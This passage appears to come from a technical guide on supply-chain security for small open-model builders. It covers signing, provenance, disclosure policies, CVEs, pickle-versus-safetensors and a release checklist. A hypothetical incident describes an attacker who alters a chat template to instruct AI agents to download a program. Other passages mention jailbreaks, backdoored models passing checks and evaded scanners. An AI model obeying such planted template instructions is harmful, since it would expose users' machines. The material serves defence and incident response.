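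Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded the full conditions under which the publisher made the file, such as the compiler, its settings and the type of processor, partly because GGUF has no field for these details. Only 19 model cards named the release of llama.cpp, the program that did the conversion.

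The researchers then tried to rebuild files from four unusually well-documented repositories, all from one publisher. Using only the information on the cards, they couldn't exactly reproduce any of the four 4-bit files. The cards left out which parts of the model the publisher had stored at higher precision, and the compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. With both details supplied, they exactly reproduced seven of the eight 4-bit and 8-bit files they tried on an ordinary PC processor.

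The example team already made a 4-bit version for its tests. It should publish that version in a separate repository with its own signature, so that users don't have to rely on a stranger's copy. The card should list the llama.cpp release, the compiler settings and the precision of each part. The team should also publish any calibration file it used to tell the converter which weights matter most. This takes perhaps half an hour. The one compiler setting that made results agree across the tested machines had no measurable effect on quality in the model Liu and Tsai checked.

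### Recording how the model was made

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a scheme for recording how a file was built. The record, called build provenance, lists the source code, the other inputs and the build system. Level 1 requires only that this record exists. At Level 2, a hosted build service must generate and sign the record, so a developer can't easily fake it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate each build and prevent it from accessing the signing key.

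The example team controls its own training machine, so it can reach Level 1 at best. It can still add the base model's commit, the version of the training script, the settings and the dates to the provenance record it keeps for its data, and put this record in the folder before signing. Users will then know the team made these claims but will have no independent evidence for them.

Training is harder to attest than compiling. Anyone can compile a program again and compare the result. Liu and Tsai note that more than 96% of packages in the main edition of Debian, a free operating system, come out identical in repeated builds. A repeated training run usually gives different weights, because graphics cards may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Liu and Tsai found a similar problem in a far smaller calculation when they recomputed a publisher's calibration file from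 the same text with the same release of llama.cpp. None of the file's 186 entries matched exactly, and quantizing the model with the new file changed 141 of its 335 blocks of weights.

Repeating the training also costs too much. Retraining the base model in the earlier EU calculation would take about 500,000 card-hours, or $1 million at $2 per card-hour. Most makers also don't publish the training data needed to do it.

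Researchers are working on partial solutions, but none that the three developers can install now. Some processors can sign a statement about which program they ran on which data, and Kliukovkin cites Atlas, a research system that uses such hardware to attest a model's whole history. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Position* that publishers could use Sigstore to prove properties of their datasets. Sharif has proposed a format for signed statements about training data, but it is an individual's draft, not an adopted internet standard.

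An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that went into a release, is more practical. Either of the two common formats will do. SPDX, an international standard for software lists, has had sections for AI models and datasets since version 3.0. The CycloneDX version is called an ML-BOM and can include a model card. The team could use a free CycloneDX tool to list the Python packages in its training environment, then add the base model and datasets by hand from the provenance record it already keeps.

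If researchers find poisoned data in a public dataset, a company with 200 models can search its bills of materials for the dataset's name instead of reading 200 model cards. But nobody checks that a builder has listed everything, and the example team can't list training data that the base model's maker never disclosed.

### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has gone furthest. It has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and marks them with a "Signed" badge, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Its example is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, where the signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, not that Meta made them.

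Google tried a different method with Kaggle, its site for sharing datasets and models. Authors uploaded models as usual, and Kaggle automatically signed each one under the uploader's identity. Authors do no extra work this way, but the signature protects the files only after upload, and someone who stole an author's password could get a valid signature too. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says in one place that Google integrated signing into Kaggle but elsewhere calls the work an experiment and a prototype, so it's unclear how many models on the site have signatures.

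IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore and describes the feature as experimental. Its instructions include the email address and login provider users should expect, so they are a good pattern for the example team to copy.

Hugging Face doesn't seem to check OMS signatures, since Digregorio and colleagues don't mention a signature check in their account of its upload scans. A builder can still upload `model.sig` like any other file. The hub also supports an older method in which developers sign each commit, and it shows a "verified" label. Users can't easily confirm the label, because the site didn't publish its users' public keys when *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined it. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a Hugging Face employee confirmed that the keys weren't public and gave no date for a change.

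Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models, on Hugging Face or across hubs. The nearest figure is for ordinary software, where *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion code commits. The share of developers who sign deliberately is probably lower, because GitHub automatically signs many changes that people make on its website. The share of models that are signed is likely far smaller still, because model signing is much newer and isn't automatic on the largest hub.

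### Uploading the model and checking it as a user

A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second needs about an hour and three-quarters for 16 GB, so the developers should start early in the evening. They should keep the repository private until a second developer has checked it:

1. Upload the signed folder with a token that can write only to this repository, and note the commit hash.
2. On another computer, the second developer downloads that exact commit into an empty folder.
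3. They run the verification command from the model card, using the email address and login provider on the team's website.
4. They change one character in a copy of the configuration file and verify the copy. It should fail. Red Hat's demonstration does the same by deleting the file.
5. They load the model with the card's own instructions and repeat the ten saved questions.
6. The team makes the repository public, deletes the write token, and publishes the commit hash on its website.

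The third step often fails for harmless reasons. Hugging Face's download program normally stores files in a shared cache and fills the model's folder with links to them. The signing tool rejects links by default. Downloading to a chosen folder avoids this, but the program may add a hidden `.cache` folder there, whose files the tool will treat as unexpected. The card should therefore include the full download command and an instruction for the verifier to ignore that folder.

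The tool's option names also vary. IBM's instructions use `--identity_provider` with an underscore, while Red Hat's build uses a hyphen. The card should name the tool version the team used to test its command. If the instructions don't work the first time, most users will probably skip verification and load the model anyway.

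## Handling faults and reports after release

The example team's model is public, and its model card gives an address for reports. A report may come from a security researcher, a home cook who got a bad answer about canning, or someone who ran an AI tool on the repository. The developers should decide in advance who reads the reports, which kinds are urgent and how to reach people who already have the files.

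### A private address and a one-page policy

A public report can tell attackers about a flaw before users can protect themselves, and a model's discussion page on the hub is public. For its code, the team can use GitHub's free setting for private vulnerability reports. For the model, a mailbox that all three developers read is enough.

A disclosure policy tells people how to report a fault and what will happen next. It usually goes in a file called SECURITY.md. The team's policy could fit on one page:

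- the reporting address, and a request to keep the details private at first
- what to send: the version or commit, the file format, the prompt and settings, and how often the fault appeared
- a first reply within five days
- permission to publish once a corrected version is out, or after 90 days in any case
- a promise not to take legal action against people who test the model in good faith
- what the team won't treat as a fault, such as refusals that disappear after further training

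OpenAI has a security team and aims to acknowledge reports within three business days (OpenAI, 2025), so five days is reasonable for a project run by three people with day jobs.

### Sorting reports and choosing a repair

The team should first try to reproduce the fault, which can take many attempts because a model's answers vary. If a fault appears in 5% of answers, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of showing it, and 60 attempts have a 95% chance. The team should also try the same prompt on the base model. If it has the same fault, its maker needs the report too, because other fine-tuned versions probably share the fault.

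The repair depends on where the fault is.

| Where the fault is | Example | Repair | Older copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The sample script loads a file unsafely | Correct the script, often in one evening | Safe once the user updates the script |
| Chat template or configuration | The template drops part of a long question | Replace the file and sign the package again | Correct once the user downloads the new file |
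| Weights | The model gives an unsafe time for canning beans | Warn users, then retrain and retest | Every copy keeps the fault |
| Weights, because of private data | The model repeats someone's phone number | Withdraw the model, remove the data and retrain from the base model | Every copy can still reveal the number |

To fix a fault in the weights, the team has to add better examples and train the model again, because there is no single faulty line to correct. It then has to repeat its tests, since the new training may make other answers worse. Meanwhile, it can add an instruction to the chat template telling the model to refer users with canning questions to an official guide. This takes an hour, but it only helps people who download the new template and don't replace its instructions with their own.

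Developers usually keep a code flaw secret until they have a fix, because a warning could show attackers how to use it. But the team should publish a warning about the canning fault the same day, because attackers gain little from it and users can protect themselves as soon as they read it.

### How flagged models spread

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that Protect AI's scanner had flagged by January 2026. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name and looked for the names in Spaces. They identified derived models from the tags builders use to name their base model.

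| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Base models of other models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One sentiment-classification model, flagged for its pickle file, appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Other builders had fine-tuned it into 24 models, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

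These figures measure exposure, and the number of actual attacks could be far smaller. A name in a program doesn't prove that anyone loaded the model, and the most-referenced model was one that Hugging Face uses for testing. The flags come from an automatic scanner, and many scanner flags reflect a risky format rather than malware. On the other hand, the search missed private code and programs that build a model's name as they run.

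The researchers then examined 1,156 Python files, excluding test code. They found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its flagged weakness, with no safeguard in the code. Some of these programs relied on default settings, which would block some of the attacks in an up-to-date version of PyTorch. None of the recurring patterns in the code included a hash or signature check.

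The makers of derived models are the easiest group for a builder to warn. In the study, the 136 flagged base models had about three derived models each on average, and none had more than 100. The study gives little evidence of how often bad behaviour passes from one model to the next. Saving a derived model in safetensors removes a pickle problem, but a fault the base model learned can survive fine-tuning.

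### Reaching people who already have the model

Once the repair passes its tests, the team should publish it as version 1.0.1 with a new signature. The team should also add a notice at the top of the old version's card, then re-sign that package because the card is one of the signed files. In the notice, the team should name the affected versions, describe the fault and explain what users should do. The old version can stay online for people who need to reproduce earlier results, unless it contains malware or reveals private data.

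Careful users pin an exact commit, so their programs won't fetch the new version or show them the notice. The team can find some of these users as the researchers did, by searching GitHub and the hub for the model's full name, and should then send each project a short message. Builders of derived models need to know whether they can just replace a file or must retrain from the corrected weights. People who publish quantized copies need the message too. The team should write to these builders privately before it publishes the details of a code flaw that attackers could exploit.

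### Which faults get a CVE number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers. A flaw in a product qualifies if it violates confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Most faults in a model's behaviour don't qualify for a CVE number. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that unsafe file loading is a flaw in the software that loads the model. It treats jailbreaks and memorised training data as properties of models in general, so users couldn't learn what to fix from a CVE number assigned to one model. NVIDIA allows one possible exception for deliberately poisoned weights, because users can identify and avoid that particular file. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to important, exploitable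 flaws in software it distributes, and assigns none to jailbreaks or hallucinations.

The rules for handling AI faults are still developing. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group had drafted a guide to these faults and concluded that most of them are in applications. MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, notes in its separate catalogue of weakness types that common AI attacks are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit.

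In the example team's case, the unsafe loading script could get a CVE number, but the canning answer couldn't. NVIDIA's position fits the CVE definition, although the company publishes many models and would have extra work if they needed numbers. That position also leaves people who use faulty weights without a shared record to check. Nguyen and colleagues point out that tools such as pip-audit warn developers about vulnerable packages, but no similar tool warns them when they load a flagged model. They propose machine-readable records that also cover derived models.

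The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires participating AI companies to contact the supplier when they find a flaw in someone else's software. If the supplier isn't a numbering authority, the company may assign a CVE number and publish a record after 72 hours, unless another authority has already done so. A small team that is away for a long weekend could therefore return to a public record of its flaw. If the team's security policy names a numbering authority, the AI company must try to work with that authority first. GitHub is a numbering authority for projects it hosts, so those projects need only a line in SECURITY.md naming it. The pilot focuses on widely used products and will probably never affect most small builders.

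### Reporting harmful behaviour

People who find harmful behaviour often don't know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal for the reporter to keep or send. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models usually has to report it to each company separately.

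The researchers built FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool meant to connect the existing systems, not to replace them. It has six required fields and shows further questions only where they apply. It produces a machine-readable report that the reporter can download or send to several organisations. FLARE-AI defines a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This would include the canning answer. The definition draws partly on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and others.

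When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Even so, the example team can accept a downloaded FLARE-AI report by email, or use the form to tell the base model's maker about an inherited fault.

Testers may also need legal protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* states that AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws. HackerOne (2026), which runs reporting programmes for companies, offers its customers a standard set of promises to testers. An organisation that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, make limited exceptions to restrictive terms and support testers if a third party pursues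 a claim. The promises cover only systems the organisation owns or controls. The example team can put a simple version in its own policy, but it can't waive the terms of the base model's licence.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose a clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would grade each report by a common standard, tell all the affected developers at once and let the researcher publish after a limited time. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper himself sent xAI evidence that its model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

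The proposal suits closed models best, because the developer can fix the running service before the researcher publishes. With an open model, a waiting period gives builders time to prepare a new version, but the old copies remain vulnerable. Small builders could still benefit if the clearinghouse reported faults in a popular base model to everyone who had fine-tuned it.

### Reports written by AI

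AI tools have made it easy to find possible flaws, but someone still has to check them. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide from OpenSSF and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, estimates that a developer needs one to eight hours to review each report. Ten reports in a week could take 10 to 80 hours. If the three developers each have ten free hours a week, even the lower figure is a third of their time.

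Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received many bad security reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports were AI slop and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

Report quality has since improved, according to Aniszczyk and colleagues, but duplicates are still a problem because many people run the same tools on the same code. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants said that their workload had risen sharply and that automation had brought limited relief. Stig Palmquist, who spoke for the Perl archive CPAN, said that long AI-generated texts also make genuine findings harder to assess.

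The number of published flaws is growing too. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quotes the analyst Jerry Gamblin, who counted an average of 174 new CVEs a day in 2026, up from 132 in 2025. He forecast 70,135 for the year, compared with 48,171 in 2025. AI isn't the only cause, since more organisations now assign CVE numbers. Gamblin also said that talk of an "apocalypse" does harm.

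Aniszczyk and colleagues recommend several countermeasures:

- Publish rules for reports, and consider asking for a private proof of concept and a proposed patch.
- State whether the project accepts AI-generated code and reports.
- Write a short threat model that includes the uses the project doesn't support, so maintainers can quickly decline reports about them.
- Use a language model to help find duplicates and sort reports.

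The threat model can also improve the reports. NVIDIA's Deana O'Meara told the CVE forum that project documents such as SECURITY.md give AI tools better context and can reduce false positives.

These rules need some changes for a model. The proof of concept can be a prompt, a commit and the number of failures in a stated number of attempts. The team can then check this with a script. The team should ask for patches only when the fault is in code. A home cook who gets a dangerous answer can't repair the weights, and should only have to send the question and the answer. If a report includes a program, the developers should run it on a machine without access tokens, since an attacker could send malware as a proof of concept.

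### A leaked token, hour by hour

Suppose that one of the developers uploads the 4-bit version and accidentally leaves the write token in a notebook on GitHub, where an attacker finds it and uses it to replace the model file. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announces an incident-response framework for threats such as data poisoning and model theft, but a stolen token is a familiar security problem that the team can respond to without special AI methods.

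At 9:00 on Saturday, a user reports that signature verification failed. Ten minutes later, a developer finds that the newest commit doesn't match the hash on the team's website. Neither of the other team members made the change, so the team acts before it knows what the new file does.

By 9:20, the developer has used a clean device to revoke every token on the account and sign out all other sessions. This must happen before any repair, because an attacker with a working token could replace the file again. The developer then makes the repository private, which stops new downloads and preserves the evidence. The team also asks the hub to save its logs and check what else the attacker changed with the token.

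At 10:00 the team publishes a warning on its website, on GitHub and on the main model's discussion page. It does not edit the main model's card, because doing so would break that model's signature. The warning gives the times and the hash of the bad file, and tells people not to load it. Anyone who has already loaded it should disconnect the machine and replace its credentials from another device.

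At 10:30 the three developers divide the work. One copies the bad file to a rented machine that holds no credentials and compares it with the signed original without loading it. The weights match, but the chat template now contains an instruction for AI agents to download a program. The second runs Gitleaks and finds the token in the notebook. If Gitleaks had found nothing, the team would have to suspect malware on a laptop and replace every key on its paper list. The third checks the main model's files and searches Sigstore's log for signatures that nobody on the team made.

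At 13:00 the team starts preparing version 1.0.1 from the original signed files, with a note on the card about the attack. The old repository's history still contains the bad file, so the team keeps that repository private and creates a new one. Uploading 5 GB takes about 35 minutes. A second developer then verifies the download on another computer, and the team makes the new repository public and deletes the new token.

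By 15:30 the developers are searching for projects that use the old repository's name. They find three derived models and write to ask the builders whether they downloaded the file after 9:00 on Friday. The hub shows 140 downloads for that day but not who made them, so most of the people who downloaded the file will learn of the attack only if they see the warning.

At 9:00 on Sunday, the team updates the warning with what it knows about the template. A manufacturer covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act might also have had to send the authorities an early warning by then. Within a week, the team publishes the cause, the exact times and the hashes, and says what it still doesn't know. It thanks the user who reported the failed verification, by name if they agree.

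## Designing tools that small teams adopt

The example team's routine now has dozens of steps and more than ten tools, and its three members, who all have day jobs, will eventually skip some of them. Many builders skip nearly all of them. Tool designers need to know why, because the remedy depends on the reason. A free course helps someone who has never heard of safetensors, but not someone whose model stopped loading after they followed security advice.

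### Why known practices go unused

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines how developers of AI projects talk about security. The researchers, who also traced flagged models through GitHub, used a classifier to pick 312,868 security discussions out of more than 2.2 million on GitHub and Hugging Face, then coded 753 posts by hand.

Broken compatibility was the most common problem, with about 35% of the posts describing files, frameworks or packages that didn't work together. The researchers' definition of security includes accidental crashes, so other people would call many of these posts ordinary bug reports. Still, they help explain why a developer with a working model may not want to change it.

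Some practices go unused because they are barely developed. Nguyen and colleagues recorded about 85 solutions for every 100 problems with outside packages and services, compared with 20 for every 100 problems with models and only 8 for every 100 problems with data. Developers often worked around a fault in a model, for instance by changing the prompt, because they had no way to repair it.

For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on other people's models and surveyed 86. Most knew about the risks. In the survey, 96% rated checking the content of a model's original training data as very or extremely important, yet only three of the 16 interviewees described looking at what a dataset contained. Lack of knowledge is harder to judge, because 86% of respondents agreed that it was a challenge but only three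 interviewees brought it up. Respondents agreed with nearly every challenge on the list, so the survey is a poor guide to which matters most.

Six interviewees mentioned a lack of money and time, and five mentioned a shortage of staff, which 83% of survey respondents also called a challenge. Vague rules waste some of the time developers have. One interviewee had to follow a ban on untrusted third-party libraries that didn't define "untrusted", so the developers sometimes had to decide for themselves. Other interviewees saved time by trusting a well-known company's model instead of checking it.

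False alarms also waste time. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran free scanners on 706 harmless pickle-based models from Hugging Face. PickleScan flagged 177 of them (25%), and Fickling flagged more than 99% of those it could read. The sample was unusual because the hub had either labelled the files "unsafe" or not scanned them successfully. But developers who get warnings about nearly every harmless file will soon stop reading them.

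Finally, security work brings builders little reward because it mostly benefits strangers. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) cites a discussion in which one developer wrote that the point of safetensors was faster loading more than protection. Designers can use speed to get a safer tool adopted, even by people who don't care about attacks.

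### Changing the default

PyTorch added its weights-only mode in 2022 but left it off by default. It began warning users in version 2.4 that the default would change, and turned the mode on in version 2.6. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained that files with plain weights would load as before, files that stored a whole model object would fail, and files with other kinds of objects would load only if the user approved each kind.

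Nobody appears to have counted how many programs used the mode before and after the switch. The best evidence concerns what the switch could break. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model used something the mode blocks. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

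Library maintainers had to adapt to PyTorch's safer default for loading models. The maintainers of Flair, a library for analysing text, switched the protection off in their own loading code so that their models would still work. Anyone who loads a Flair model through that code loses the new default without choosing to. ONNX Runtime's maintainers instead changed their code to prefer the safer mode, as *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* describes. According to PyTorch's documentation, the default applies only if the program doesn't supply its own pickle module.

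A user in the forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model* had turned on the loading protection and approved one function, as the instructions suggest, but the file still failed to load. Users may have to approve functions over several rounds, but they can turn the protection off with one word. A better error message would offer a safe repair that is just as quick, such as a command that converts the file on an isolated machine.

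Rules tailored to each library would break fewer harmless models. Kellas and colleagues built a loader that reads a library's source code to work out what its models need, and allows only that. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models, blocked all 84 malicious ones, and added about 2.6% to loading time. A fifth of the harmless models failed to load, so it isn't ready to be a default. Leaving developers to write their own loaders may be worse. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a study in which a quarter of the projects examined had insecure custom loaders.

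Safetensors shows how a default can change the format in which builders save models. Hugging Face's transformers library began saving models in safetensors by default in November 2023. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found them in only 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The first figure covers repositories of every age and the second only new ones, so the hub as a whole has changed less than a direct comparison implies. The difference still suggests that most builders of popular new models have stopped using pickle, probably without making a decision about security.

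### Doing the work at the hub

Hugging Face also offers a service that converts a repository's PyTorch weights to safetensors and proposes the new file to the owner, who only has to accept it. Anyone can request a conversion for any public repository. By August 2024 the service had made proposals to 35,094 repositories. Casey and colleagues found that owners had accepted 13.9% of the proposals and left 83.5% open.

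This is still a better result than it sounds, because few owners would have converted their files unaided. The researchers also followed 1,032 repositories that were older than the format but still active in 2024. About 400 had adopted safetensors through the service, and almost 96% of all the changes that added the format came from it.

Some owners had good reasons to hesitate. They reported converted files that crashed, failed to load or gave worse results. In February 2024 HiddenLayer also showed that an attacker could hijack the conversion service, because it had to load untrusted PyTorch files to convert them. Nearly 99% of the repositories that used the service kept their old pickle files, so a program that requests that format can still load them.

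Scanning requires even less work from builders because it happens automatically. Of the 9,544 pickle-based files that Qin and colleagues found in popular new repositories, 93% had a scan result. The hub labelled 5,840 files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and the researchers classed all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. The hub pays for the computing, but users still have to judge many files themselves, because about a third of the results are "caution" labels that don't indicate whether anything is wrong.

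Scanners that check how a file uses a function could reduce this burden. Qin and colleagues built one that follows a pickle file's instructions without running the dangerous ones, then judges what the file is meant to do. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test and flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The researchers assembled the test themselves, so someone else should repeat it before a hub relies on the tool.

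### Building the practice into a tool people already use

Nobody has measured what happens when a training library automatically signs models or writes a bill of materials. The closest case is the Python Package Index (PyPI). Since late 2024, the standard GitHub job for publishing Python packages has attached a signed record of where each release came from, if the project uses trusted publishing. Developers don't have to learn a command or keep a key. PyPI reported that about 17% of uploads in 2025 had such a record.

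The change broke some publishing jobs. A job that first sent the same files to PyPI's test site could fail on the second upload because the record already existed. The maintainers of PyPI and of the publishing job did most of the work. The 17% figure covers only signing. Python's standard installer doesn't check the records, so most users get no protection from them yet.

A training library would be a good place to generate a model's bill of materials, because it already has most of the information needed. Hugging Face's training software drafts a model card with the base model's name and the training settings. If it also saved the base model's commit, the version of each dataset and the installed packages, developers would not have to reconstruct them by hand later.

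### Making it compulsory

GitHub reported in May 2022 that about 16.5% of its active users had two-factor login, as did only 6.4% of users on npm, the JavaScript package registry it owns. It then phased in a two-factor requirement for everyone who contributes code. By its own count, about 95% of the contributors it told to enrol in 2023 did so. No voluntary campaign in this section comes close to that rate, but GitHub's contributors would have lost access to their projects if they had refused.

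PyPI began its two-factor authentication mandate in 2022 with the 1% of projects that had the most downloads, and Google gave their maintainers 4,000 security keys. The developer of one small but popular package, atomicwrites, didn't want the extra duty. He deleted the package and uploaded it again to reset its download count, which removed the old versions and broke other people's builds. The maintainers who have to do the extra work are often unpaid, and some will leave.

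A mandate also covers only what is written into it. Mandatory two-factor login would not have stopped the attacks on LiteLLM, because the attackers used stolen tokens. A hub's ban on new pickle uploads would affect about 9% of popular new repositories, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The hub would need a reliable converter first, and an exception for models that safetensors can't store.

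For small teams, defaults and integration are the best place to start because they save time. Hubs should do the work that takes computing power but no knowledge of the project, such as converting files. They should mandate only practices that take little effort, are easy to check and matter to other people's safety. Two-factor login meets these criteria, but a detailed threat model doesn't, because a hub can't tell whether it is thoughtful or just filler.

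### Whether safe formats make a model popular

The prospect of more users is probably a weak incentive for builders to adopt safetensors. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. Safetensors was more common among models with many downloads, but the association was weak (0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1), and for likes it was negligible (0.069). The format wasn't among the ten most useful features for predicting downloads or likes.

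The study is observational, so it can't show that the format attracts users. Well-known companies may draw more downloads and also use newer software that saves in safetensors automatically. Wu and colleagues didn't control for a maker's reputation beyond broad categories such as "company" or "university". They also left out models with fewer than two likes, models under about 300 megabytes and recent uploads. That removed more than 97% of the models they collected, including most of those from small builders.

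Documentation had a stronger association with popularity. The model cards of the most-downloaded models had a median of 451 words, against 234 for unpopular models, and usually had more code examples and links. Popular makers may have more time to write, so a longer card won't necessarily bring more downloads. A tool that drafts a good card still gives builders something they want. In Gao and colleagues' survey, poor documentation tied as the highest-rated challenge, yet between 24% and 34% of respondents gave their own documentation low priority.

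### A starter kit with one command

The example team needs a tool that turns a finished model into a release. It could type `release-kit ./final-model` (an invented name) and answer a few questions the first time. The kit would need these inputs:

- the folder with the finished model
- the base model's name and commit, and the provenance record for the fine-tuning data
- the test logs for both models, with the limits the team chose before testing
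- the team's contact address and signing account

The kit would copy only the necessary files into a clean folder, run the checks in the table, draft the model card and write the bill of materials. After the developers edited the card, the kit would sign the package, upload it to a private repository and verify a fresh download. Only a person could make the repository public.

| What the kit checks | Free part it could use | If the check fails |
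|---|---|---|
| The package contains no access tokens | Gitleaks | Blocks |
| All weights are in safetensors, with no pickle or Python files | The safetensors library | Blocks |
| Ten saved questions still get the same answers | transformers | Blocks |
| The test logs belong to these exact weights | Inspect's logs and a file hash | Blocks |
| The card gives a licence, a base model and a contact address | Hugging Face's software for model cards | Blocks |
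| The downloaded copy matches the signature | `model_signing` | Blocks |
| Refusals have not fallen below the team's limit | Inspect | Warns |
| The chat template matches the base model's | A text comparison | Warns |
| The training packages have no known flaws | pip-audit | Warns |
| Every part of the data has a known source | The provenance record | Warns, and adds the gap to the card |

A check should block a release only if it rarely gives a false alarm and the team can fix the problem quickly. Ten independent blocking checks, each with a 2% false alarm rate, would stop nearly a fifth of good releases. The kit therefore bans pickle files instead of scanning them. A ban doesn't require judging whether a file is malicious, whereas PickleScan raised too many false alarms on the 706 harmless models to be usable as a blocking check.

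A drop in refusals only produces a warning because automatic graders make many mistakes. The developers should read some of the answers before deciding whether to publish, and a serious drop should still stop them. A change to the chat template may be deliberate, so the kit should show the changed lines and prompt someone to approve them.

If the kit finds a pickle file, it should offer to convert it, then compare every block of weights with the original and repeat the saved questions. This addresses the complaint that conversion breaks models. Developers will sometimes need to override a failed check, for instance when Gitleaks flags a sample string as a token. Each exception should include a written reason and apply only to one file with one hash, so that the check stays on for later releases.

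Most parts of a secure development program for small model builders exist, but nobody appears to have published a maintained program that combines them. OpenSSF's *AI/ML Security Working Group* lists version 1.0 of the model-signing specification and a free course on secure development with AI, and free CycloneDX tools can list the software in a bill of materials. The hardest missing piece is a shared record that connects the training run, the test results and the signed files. Without it, a developer can easily test one version of a model and upload another, or leave an old refusal score on a new model's card.

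A skilled programmer might write a first version of the kit in a few weeks. Someone would then have to maintain it, because each part changes on its own schedule, and a kit that fails after every update would add to the compatibility problems that already put developers off. No kit can reliably check a model's weights for hidden behaviour.

### When a green label misleads

The strongest objection to such a kit is that people will treat a passing result as a guarantee of safety. Attackers can run the kit too. A model with a backdoor would pass every blocking check if it contained only safetensors files, carried a valid signature from the attacker's account and had an excellent model card. Builders may also become less careful, because three tired developers have less reason to read 200 test answers once the checks pass.

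There is some evidence for this worry. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, developers felt much more comfortable when Keras's safe mode was on, although the researchers had found ways around it. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees expected fewer attacks from models in safetensors. That is reasonable for attacks hidden in the file, but not for attacks that work through what the model has learned. Nguyen and colleagues warn of a false sense of security, giving the example of a tool for detecting malicious prompts that users could bypass with misspelled words. None of this work measures whether labels change what people download, and nobody seems to have tested different wordings on a model hub.

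Stating exactly what the tool checked is better than removing all labels. Without labels, users would be left with download counts and famous names, which are worse guides.

| Misleading result | Better result |
|---|---|
| Safe | The weight files contain no code. We did not test for hidden behaviour. |
| Verified | Signed by the account recipes@example.org. This does not show that the model is safe. |
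| No threats found | Not checked: the scanner cannot read this format. |
| Refuses harmful requests | Refused 470 of 500 test requests. Anyone can remove the refusals with further training. |
| All checks passed | This version passed nine checks, and one gave a warning about the source of some data. |

The third row matters most for scanners. Qin and colleagues tested three of them on malicious files that hide pickle data in places the loading software reads but the scanner doesn't. None of the three could scan any of these files. A failed scan gives no evidence about whether a file is safe, so "not checked" needs its own symbol and should never share a colour with a pass.

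The kit shouldn't combine its results into a single score or badge, because readers couldn't tell a missing email address from a sharp drop in refusals. Each result should name the commit it applies to and disappear from the page when the files change. Many people won't read past the first line of a longer label, so the limit of the check should come right after the result, not in a footnote.

The developers can test the wording in an evening. They could show the page to ten people who might use the model and ask whether the model could still contain a backdoor or give dangerous advice. If three of them say no, the developers should rewrite the label before publishing the model.

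## Paying for the tools and reaching developers widely

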